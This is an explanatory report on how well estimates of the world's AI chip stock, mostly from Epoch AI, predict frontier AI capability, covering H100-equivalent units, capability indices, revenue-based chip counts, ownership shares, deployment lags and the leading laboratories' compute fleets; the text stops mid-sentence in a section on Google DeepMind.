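# How well aggregate compute and chip inventory figures forecast frontier AI capability

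## What do compute figures measure, and what are they asked to predict?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Companies buy it as specialised chips. Chip makers publish their revenue, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute exists, which they can't do for most of what happens inside an AI laboratory. Forecasters use these estimates to predict how capable the best AI systems will become, and when. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips, data centres and models.

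### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. A chip's capacity is a rate, measured in operations per second.

Chips differ too much in speed to be compared by count alone, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

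To get from chips to training compute, take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days. Each has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Chips never sustain their peak in a real training run, because they wait for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 40% of it (the utilisation). Then:

$$100{,}000 \times 2\times10^{15} \times 0.40 \times (90 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}) \approx 6\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

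(own arithmetic). If the laboratory trains with 16-bit numbers instead, which an H100 handles at half the speed, the estimate halves to 3 × 10^26. Different assumptions about utilisation would change it further.

H100e is also based on a chip's rated peak speed, which doesn't reflect memory or the links between chips. Both matter a great deal when a model serves users. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference (running a finished model) that takes them into account. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's collection of work on the subject, reports that capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through many steps by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute.

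The compute stock is the combined capacity of all AI chips sold or installed up to a given date, and each year's additions increase it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e when the database opened. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Under steady growth at that pace, 60% of the stock is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's totals therefore lose little accuracy by not subtracting retired chips.

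### Why more compute tends to give better models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, over and over, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) after each error. As a rule of thumb this costs six FLOP per parameter per piece of text. More compute therefore buys a larger model, or more reading, or some of each. Researchers have found that the prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, provided that model size and data grow in balance. These regularities are the scaling laws, and in their simplest form they look like this:

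$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + k \times \text{compute}^{-a}$$

The exponent *a* is small. If it were 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the error above the floor by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by another 11% (own arithmetic). Error therefore keeps falling, but each further cut of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last. The laws describe only prediction error, though, whereas users care about what a model can do. How far a reduction in error improves useful ability has to be measured, and the regressions discussed later attempt to do so.

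Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If a laboratory trains a model with ten times the FLOP of its last one, using methods that need a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Nobody observes effective compute directly, and newer models tend to use both better methods and more FLOP, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

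Some of the progress in AI during 2025 would have been hard to predict from a simple count of training FLOP. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25% within the year. It attributes this and similar gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers, and says they came largely without larger training runs. The article is an opinion piece and gives no compute totals. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the gains show that the size of the largest run is a poor summary of compute, but they don't show that compute stopped mattering.

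### What forecasters try to predict: the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a good one lasts between one and three years before the best models score near 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, borrows a method from school testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

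$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty and different slope. Between ECI 140 and ECI 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they share no test at all.

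Using one number for "capability" is defensible only if benchmarks broadly agree on which models are better, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of this agreement is unsurprising, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

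The ECI scale, like Celsius, has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. A model's gain can therefore be stated in points, such as ten points, but not as a percentage increase in capability.

In November 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model, which yields a probability distribution for each score instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI still maps the results linearly onto the same two anchors, but now reports each model's average with a 90% credible interval. The anchors have no interval because Epoch AI sets their values, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. Individual scores can shift, as they did before the change, because each new batch of results alters the whole fit. For example, the original version of GPT-4 scored 125.7 in one of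 Epoch AI's earlier tables and 126.2 in another. A forecaster should therefore take a whole series from one edition of the index, since anyone who combines old and new scores could mistake a refit for progress.

The ECI is useful for testing compute forecasts because it uses only benchmark scores, without release dates or compute figures. Any relation between the ECI and compute is therefore a finding rather than an artifact of the method.

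The index also has weaknesses, some of which bear directly on compute. A model's score depends on how long it may reason before it answers, which uses compute at the time of use. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended reasoning, 138.3 with an allowance of 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) and 139.2 with 64,000, a gain of three points from the same trained model. The index also becomes less precise as systems approach the maximum score on its benchmarks, so its error bars are widest for the systems that matter most to a forecaster of frontier capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay with a toy version of the index, estimates a score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, for a system that scores 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and 176, give or take 4, for one that scores 95%.

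A high ECI also does not guarantee competence at a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including the two at the top of the index, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* offers a partial explanation. It splits the single score into four and adds human baselines. By the summer of 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on "fluid intelligence", and a single average hides much of this unevenness.

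### What forecasters try to predict: the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a person. It records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly software work, and then which of those tasks a model completes. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Bengio and colleagues cite a rise in the time horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

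The two-hour figure measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. It is based on a 50% success rate, so the model fails half the tasks of that length, which few employers would accept. A horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to law or plumbing.

When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI noted that a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A ten-point gain would then mean a fourfold longer horizon (this report's arithmetic), so linear growth in the ECI would correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* warns against treating the two measures as independent evidence when they agree, because people design benchmarks in response to the models of the day. An acceleration that appears in both could come from a shared artefact.

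### The chain from chip to capability

Between a chip leaving the factory and a score on either measure lie eight steps.

1. A manufacturer sells the chip. Epoch AI's sales estimates start here, and most of them carry an uncertainty of about 1.5 times in either direction.
2. An operator installs it and supplies power. The wait between sale and first use is the deployment lag. If it were six months for every chip, more than a third of all capacity ever sold would still be idle at the growth rate above (own arithmetic).
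3. Some company or government holds it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) located about three-quarters of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, but location does not settle who uses a machine that customers can rent from abroad.
4. A leading laboratory uses it. The term here covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose consumption Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) keeps compute used apart from compute owned.
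5. The laboratory spends it on research compute, meaning experiments and training together, and not on serving users.
6. It puts part of that research compute into one training run.
7. The run produces a model, good or bad, depending on data, methods and whether anything broke.
8. The laboratory releases the model, and outsiders can test it. It may also hold the model back.

An aggregate compute figure records chip sales and, less reliably, whether the chips are installed and who holds them. Forecasters have to assume the rest. Suppose a forecaster must guess five quantities (the share of chips in operation, the laboratory's share of those, the share it uses for research, the share that goes to one run, and utilisation) and knows each to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the estimate of training compute is good to within a factor of about 2.5. If they all run in the same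 direction, it is good only to within a factor of 7.6 (own arithmetic). Neither range includes the error from converting FLOP into capability.

Growth rates are less of a problem. If all the shares stay constant, training compute grows exactly as fast as the stock. But the shares probably change. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity worldwide.

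### Three uses of a compute figure

How much this matters depends on what the figure is used for. Predicting the date of a capability is the most demanding use, because it relies on every step in the chain and assumes that the relation between compute and capability will hold beyond the observed range. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, a 2.5-fold error in the compute figure shifts the predicted date at which a laboratory reaches a given amount by about a year (own arithmetic).

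Ranking actors is easier in one respect, because errors common to all of them drop out. If Epoch AI overrates every chip by a fifth, the order stays the same. Errors specific to one actor, such as miscounting its rented or undisclosed chips, can still change the order, so a ranking is more reliable when the gap is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. No plausible correction would reverse that order, but the laboratories using these data centres may rank differently.

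The least demanding use of compute figures is to set limits on what an actor can do. A training run of 10^28 FLOP, completed in 90 days at 40% utilisation, needs about 1.6 million H100e (own arithmetic). An actor with access to half as many cannot complete it in that time, however talented its staff. This conclusion requires a complete count of the actor's chips, but no knowledge of research budgets or release plans. The limit applies to FLOP rather than capability. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given performance, so the same 800,000 chips can produce a better model each year.

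## How are the world's AI chips counted?

No chip maker publishes a full count of the AI chips it sells, but most publish revenue, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the number of chips. Its database first covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and has since added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. It still leaves out some chips that companies make for their own use, such as Meta's MTIA. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of these.

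### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips by splitting each company's reported revenue between chip models, then dividing each model's share by its estimated average price. It multiplies each count by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

Take Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI puts customers' spending on it at about $23.3 billion and its average price at $43,000. The table counts each B300 as 2.53 H100e. Then:

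$$\frac{\$23.3\ \text{billion}}{\$43{,}000} \approx 541{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

$$541{,}000 \times 2.53 \approx 1.37\ \text{million H100e}$$

This calculation retraces the estimate without testing it, because the table derives its spending figure from the chip count and the price. It does show how an error in the price would change the chip count. If the true average price were $39,000, the same revenue would mean 10% more chips (own arithmetic).

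Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with Monte Carlo sampling. It gives each uncertain input, such as the price, a probability distribution, then draws a random value for each input and calculates the chip count. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the median count as its estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% interval. For the B300 in that quarter, the interval runs from 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e, which is fairly narrow for this database. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures because Nvidia has directly disclosed some of its total shipments.

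Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI converts the sales figures by assuming a constant rate of sales within each financial quarter. This makes the calendar figures less precise around the launch of a new chip, when sales climb within weeks.

Google's TPUs need a different starting point because Google was the only buyer until 2026. Broadcom, which helps design the TPUs and supplies them to Google, discloses enough about this business for Epoch AI to estimate what Google pays. The split between TPU generations is harder to estimate and matters more than the total. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 73,000 H100e of the older TPU v5e or 229,000 H100e of the newer v6e (own arithmetic). When Epoch AI revised its model to assume a faster switch to the newer chips, its estimate of TPU compute rose by 36%, while its estimates of the number of chips and their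 cost rose by only 5% and 3%.

Amazon and Huawei publish no comparable revenue, so Epoch AI combines analyst estimates, press reports and what it knows about large data centres. The resulting estimates are rougher. The table lists 425,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in each of the first two quarters of 2025 and 575,000 in each of the last two, with no interval. Epoch AI is fairly confident only that Amazon shipped more than two million over 2024 and 2025. It calls its intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled". The table lists 150,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in every quarter of 2025, so readers can't use it to tell whether Huawei's output rose between spring and autumn of that year.

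### From chips to owners

A second Epoch AI database assigns the chips to owners. This was simple for Google's and Amazon's own chips through 2025, since each company kept what it ordered, but it gets harder in 2026. Broadcom says Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of that year's TPU production if forecasts of total production hold.

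Most of the work goes into estimating the number of Nvidia chips, which make up nearly two-thirds of the stock. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but the customers included in that group have changed. For most of 2025 the statement covered "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it covered the top five, including Meta. Epoch AI therefore estimates that the five firms' combined share fell to about 53% in that quarter, from closer to 60%, even though Nvidia's wording barely changed.

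Epoch AI divides this revenue among the firms by averaging two sets of analyst estimates, from Bloomberg and from the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's figures are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips that cloud firms don't buy. Data centres made up 88% of that total in 2024, so dividing Microsoft's 19% by 0.88 gives its share of data-centre revenue, about 21%.

The analyst figures end around the start of 2025, just before a year in which Nvidia's sales nearly tripled in H100e. Epoch AI extends them using capital spending. Meta buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. Epoch AI judged that implausible during an AI building boom and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta,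 mostly on equipment rather than buildings, so Epoch AI estimated its share at 7% or 8%.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, most of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because large buyers get a discount. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

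$$\frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch AI raises the cloud firms' chip counts by that factor.

Capital spending is a loose check that could probably catch a 50% error in Meta's share, but not a 10% error. It is a weaker check for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses. For Oracle, the estimate can be compared with a physical site. It implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, held about 250,000 by September. One flagship project could believably take half of a year's purchases, but a third or two-thirds would also be believable.

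The five firms account for about 60% of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI counts the chips of xAI (now SpaceXAI) from the capacity of its Memphis data centres, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and tracks CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, through its filings. It puts official sales to China in a separate category. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute remains under "Other", and nobody has published a full breakdown of it. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Nvidia also sells to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote and companies usually own. These sales made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The smaller cloud companies and sovereign projects overlap heavily, so adding the two groups would count some chips twice.

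Epoch AI estimates that the five cloud firms held 71% of the world's AI compute across all vendors at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is higher than their share of Nvidia compute because all TPU and Trainium chips go to Google or Amazon. The estimate also depends on how much of Nvidia's compute the five firms are assumed to hold. Recalculating from the published parts, with most of AMD's compute and 60% of Nvidia's, gives a share of about 69%, while using 55% of Nvidia's gives 66% (own arithmetic). Two editions of the data can therefore give 71% and about two-thirds even if chip ownership has not changed.

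Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty intervals for two companies can overlap even when it is fairly certain which one owns more, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and these figures count it under the companies that own the chips.

### The totals, and how fast they grow

Epoch AI's first total, more than 15 million H100e, dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The quarterly table from the end of that month adds up to 16.5 million through September 2025, or 18.1 million including the few weeks of the fourth quarter that Nvidia's accounts then covered. If sales continued at the same rate for the rest of that quarter, the stock at the end of 2025 was between 20 and 21 million H100e (own arithmetic).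 The same table gives 6.9 million for the end of 2024, so this estimate fits Epoch AI's later statement that the stock tripled during 2025.

The clearest evidence for 2026 is a growth rate in *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of work on the subject. In a finding dated 18 November 2026, Jason Li reports that the stock, measured by peak 8-bit speed, grew 2.6-fold in the year ending with the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the January table's mid-2025 figure of 12.6 million H100e by 2.6 gives about 33 million for mid-2026 (own arithmetic). This estimate mixes two editions of the data, so it could easily be off by a few million. Sales have kept rising since. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than all the tracked vendors together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

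The best-known growth figure is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 and a doubling time of seven months. Epoch AI obtained it by fitting an exponential curve to the compute sold in each quarter. Fitting quarterly sales is better than fitting the stock, because the database excludes everything sold before its 2022 start, so the recorded stock overstates growth in the early years.

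In October 2026 Epoch AI split the period in two and found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold figure averages the two. A forecaster who extended it for two years would expect 74% more new capacity per quarter by the end than one who used 2.5 (own arithmetic). An older Epoch AI estimate, which covered only Nvidia's chips and went back to 2019, was 2.3-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

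The 3.3 figure also partly reflects companies entering the data. Nvidia's data begin in early 2022 and Google's at the end of that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei appear only in 2024, so their earlier AI chip sales are missing and their arrival looks like growth. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because the three made up less than 10% of chip production in early 2024. In its own table, they made up 9% of the accumulated stock at that point but 25% of the quarter's sales (own arithmetic). The sales share is the relevant one because the curve is fitted to sales.

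Including vendors whose data start late noticeably changes the growth estimate. A refit to the complete quarters up to September 2025 gives 3.9-fold growth a year with all vendors, 3.6-fold with only Nvidia and Google, and 3.3-fold with Nvidia alone (own arithmetic). Leaving the late vendors out assumes that they grew as fast as Nvidia and Google, while including them only from 2024 assumes that they sold nothing earlier. The true rate is probably between 3.6 and 3.9. Separately, the refit is higher than Epoch AI's 3.3. Treating the unfinished last quarter of 2025 as complete lowers the refit to about 3.4, which may explain most of the gap. All of these values are inside the published interval. The 2.5-fold rate since 2024 avoids the problem of late entry because the original five vendors all have data for the whole period.

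### Checks from outside the accounts

Data centres are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database that uses these images and permits to estimate the compute, power and construction dates of individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier used public reports to catalogue more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Site data can establish a minimum number of chips, and Epoch AI uses them this way for Amazon, whose Trainium sites provide a lower bound for an otherwise weak estimate. They can't confirm the world total, because the tracked sites hold only a minority of it. The largest sites are also unrepresentative of the rest. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for new capacity worldwide.

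Chip counts can be checked more closely when a company reports its electric power. CoreWeave reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. After subtracting the previous year's fleet, Epoch AI gets 1,472 watts for each chip added in 2024. Its independent estimate from server specifications is 1,454 watts. For the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts but no chip count, and Epoch AI estimates 781,000 H100e in operation. Epoch AI checked this estimate against the ratio of compute to power at Abilene, which implies 734,000 H100e, and against CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

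The agreement is good, but it covers only one company, which has about 4% of the world's stock (own arithmetic). The tests also share some assumptions with the estimate. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers, and the Abilene ratio is itself an Epoch AI estimate.

A third check uses the supply of parts. Making an AI chip requires advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the processor to the memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the wafers and does the packaging. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* estimates how much of the world's supply of each went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and the end of 2025. It estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported monthly capacity, and memory from suppliers' disclosures.

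Comparing the chip counts with TSMC's packaging capacity can expose a large overcount, because the counted chips would require more packaging than TSMC could provide. The comparison is poor at detecting an undercount. Epoch AI calculates the demand for parts from its own chip sales data, so missing chips would make it look as though more parts were left over for other customers. The comparison does not cover Huawei or Cambricon.

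Customs records come closest to an independent count of where chips end up. In October 2026 Epoch AI used them, along with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In the January sales table, Huawei's chips and Nvidia's models for China make up about 6% of the stock by September 2025 (own arithmetic). The 10% and 6% figures cover different periods and perhaps different vendors, so they don't show that either method is wrong. The gap of about four percentage points is still large relative to China's share, and forecasters who compare countries should treat that share as uncertain by at least that much.

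### The choice of unit

All the totals so far use H100e, which depends only on rated 8-bit speed. Prices suggest that buyers care about other things too. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.3 H100e, yet Epoch AI estimates that it sells for $12,500, half the price of an H100. Nvidia's market power may explain part of that difference, and another part is probably that customers get less work out of the AMD chip than its rating implies.

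The unit matters even more for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent works from a growing body of text. To avoid reprocessing that text at each step, the system stores intermediate results in a cache, which takes up a lot of memory. Performance therefore depends on memory capacity and on how fast chips can pass the stored data to each other, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, but H100e includes neither.

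Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains how it works. In the standard task, the model has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. By this measure, total capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

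Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, accounts for most of the difference. In mid-2026 it made up about half of the stock measured by peak speed and 73% measured by capacity to run agents. According to the index, a GB300, the B300 as sold in Nvidia's large server racks, can serve eight times as many agents as an H200. Measured in H100e, it counts for only about 2.5 times as much as an H200 (own arithmetic).

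The index is still based on hardware specifications and leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The estimate of 4.6-fold growth holds if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but real capacity grew more slowly if newer chips fall further short because their software is less mature. Epoch AI expects growth by this measure to slow because the move from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin should increase capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold.

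H100e remains the more natural unit for estimating the FLOP in a training run. But a forecaster who used it to estimate how many agents the world could run would have missed more than half of the growth in a single year (own arithmetic). Reinforcement learning falls between these two uses, because the model has to generate many long attempts at a problem before it can train on them.

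## How much of the world's AI compute reaches the leading laboratories?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute. The five leading laboratories used about 6 million of them. Some of the remaining chips were not yet running, and most of the rest ran workloads other than frontier models.

### From sold to running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the compute in operation from earlier chip sales. If chips take one quarter to deploy, those in operation at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million, a difference of more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet.

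There is little evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". These figures exclude the time before delivery, and Nvidia often sells to a server manufacturer and books the revenue before any cloud company has received the chips. Problems with new hardware can also add to the lag, and Epoch AI notes that in early 2025 overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months.

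Applying one lag to every chip introduces an error. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start immediately. If the stock triples every year, 56% of all capacity ever sold is running, but a forecaster who applied the typical one-year lag to every chip would estimate 33% (own arithmetic). That estimate leaves out the chips bought in the past year that started immediately, and the past year's purchases make up two-thirds of the stock.

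A constant lag between when chips are sold and when they start running lowers the running stock without changing its growth rate, but a change in the lag also changes the growth rate. If the lag lengthened from one quarter to two during a year in which the sold stock tripled, the running stock would grow only 2.3-fold (own arithmetic).

Power shortages are the most obvious reason the lag might lengthen. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Crusoe, which develops OpenAI's site in Abilene, got a permit for its own 360-megawatt power plant. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* cites reporting by Bloomberg and Ed Zitron that roughly half of the data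 centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation.

These figures describe buildings, though, and neither source counts chips that buyers have received but can't power. A company whose site is late can postpone its chip order, so a late building doesn't always mean idle chips. Epoch AI argues that a stockpile of unused chips can't grow for long, because customers would eventually stop buying chips they can't install. This argument is weaker for the latest quarters, since customers might hoard chips for a while to secure supply. But sales kept rising through 2026, which makes a very large stockpile at the end of 2025 unlikely and favours the shorter lag.

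Announced capacity is even further from running chips. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 gigawatts in use.

### What the five laboratories use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

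| Laboratory | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Top of interval ÷ bottom (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The figures cover all the chips available to a laboratory, including idle ones. The intervals come from the same kind of random sampling as the sales estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that some of the inputs are partly guesswork. The intervals also change between model runs. The accompanying documentation puts SpaceXAI at 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, because it assumes a one-in-three chance that part of a new cluster was already running.

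The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of a running stock of 16 million. If a longer lag reduced that stock to 12 million, the share would be about 47% (own arithmetic) rather than 51%, because the lag would also shrink the running fleets of Google and Meta. Either way, the five laboratories probably had less than half of the compute in operation. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as advertising, content recommendation, open-weight models, and AI for biology or video.

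### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate how many chips this represents, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's cloud providers filled each year's added capacity with the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling shortly before. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

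An H100 needs about 1,450 watts on this basis. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s. At those rates, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 would come to 1.3 million H100e with only H100s, or 2.3 million with only GB200s (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's estimated mix of chips puts the total at 1.74 million, up from 386,000 in 2024 and 103,000 in 2023. Power roughly tripled each year, or grew about ninefold over the two years, while compute grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more per watt.

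The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. If it included power for cooling and other overhead as well as for the computers, its fleet was only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance.

OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its reported cloud bill. The 2025 bill was $16.3 billion, which implies 1.64 million H100e at rental prices at the time, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the cloud bill implies 506,000 H100e, while power implies about 384,000. The two methods therefore disagree on how much OpenAI's compute grew in 2025, with power implying 4.5-fold growth and the cloud bill 3.2-fold (own arithmetic). Epoch AI prefers the power method because it doesn't require converting a yearly bill into a year-end fleet.

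The estimate for Anthropic starts from a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic, its competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing has since narrowed the gap slightly. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, which is 45% of OpenAI's bill (own arithmetic), though the two figures may not cover the same costs. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain much of the remaining gap. Physical evidence also supports a figure above 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

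Epoch AI's compute estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover the same things. Cloud companies serve both laboratories' models to their own customers. Epoch AI counts the chips used for this in the total for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not in the total for OpenAI, which does not. Including the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

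### Why Google and Meta are hardest to estimate

Google's chips are easier to count than the share its laboratory gets. Epoch AI puts the whole company's fleet at 4.98 million H100e, with an interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. About 69% of it was probably running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. But Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, so DeepMind's compute falls on both sides of that split. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

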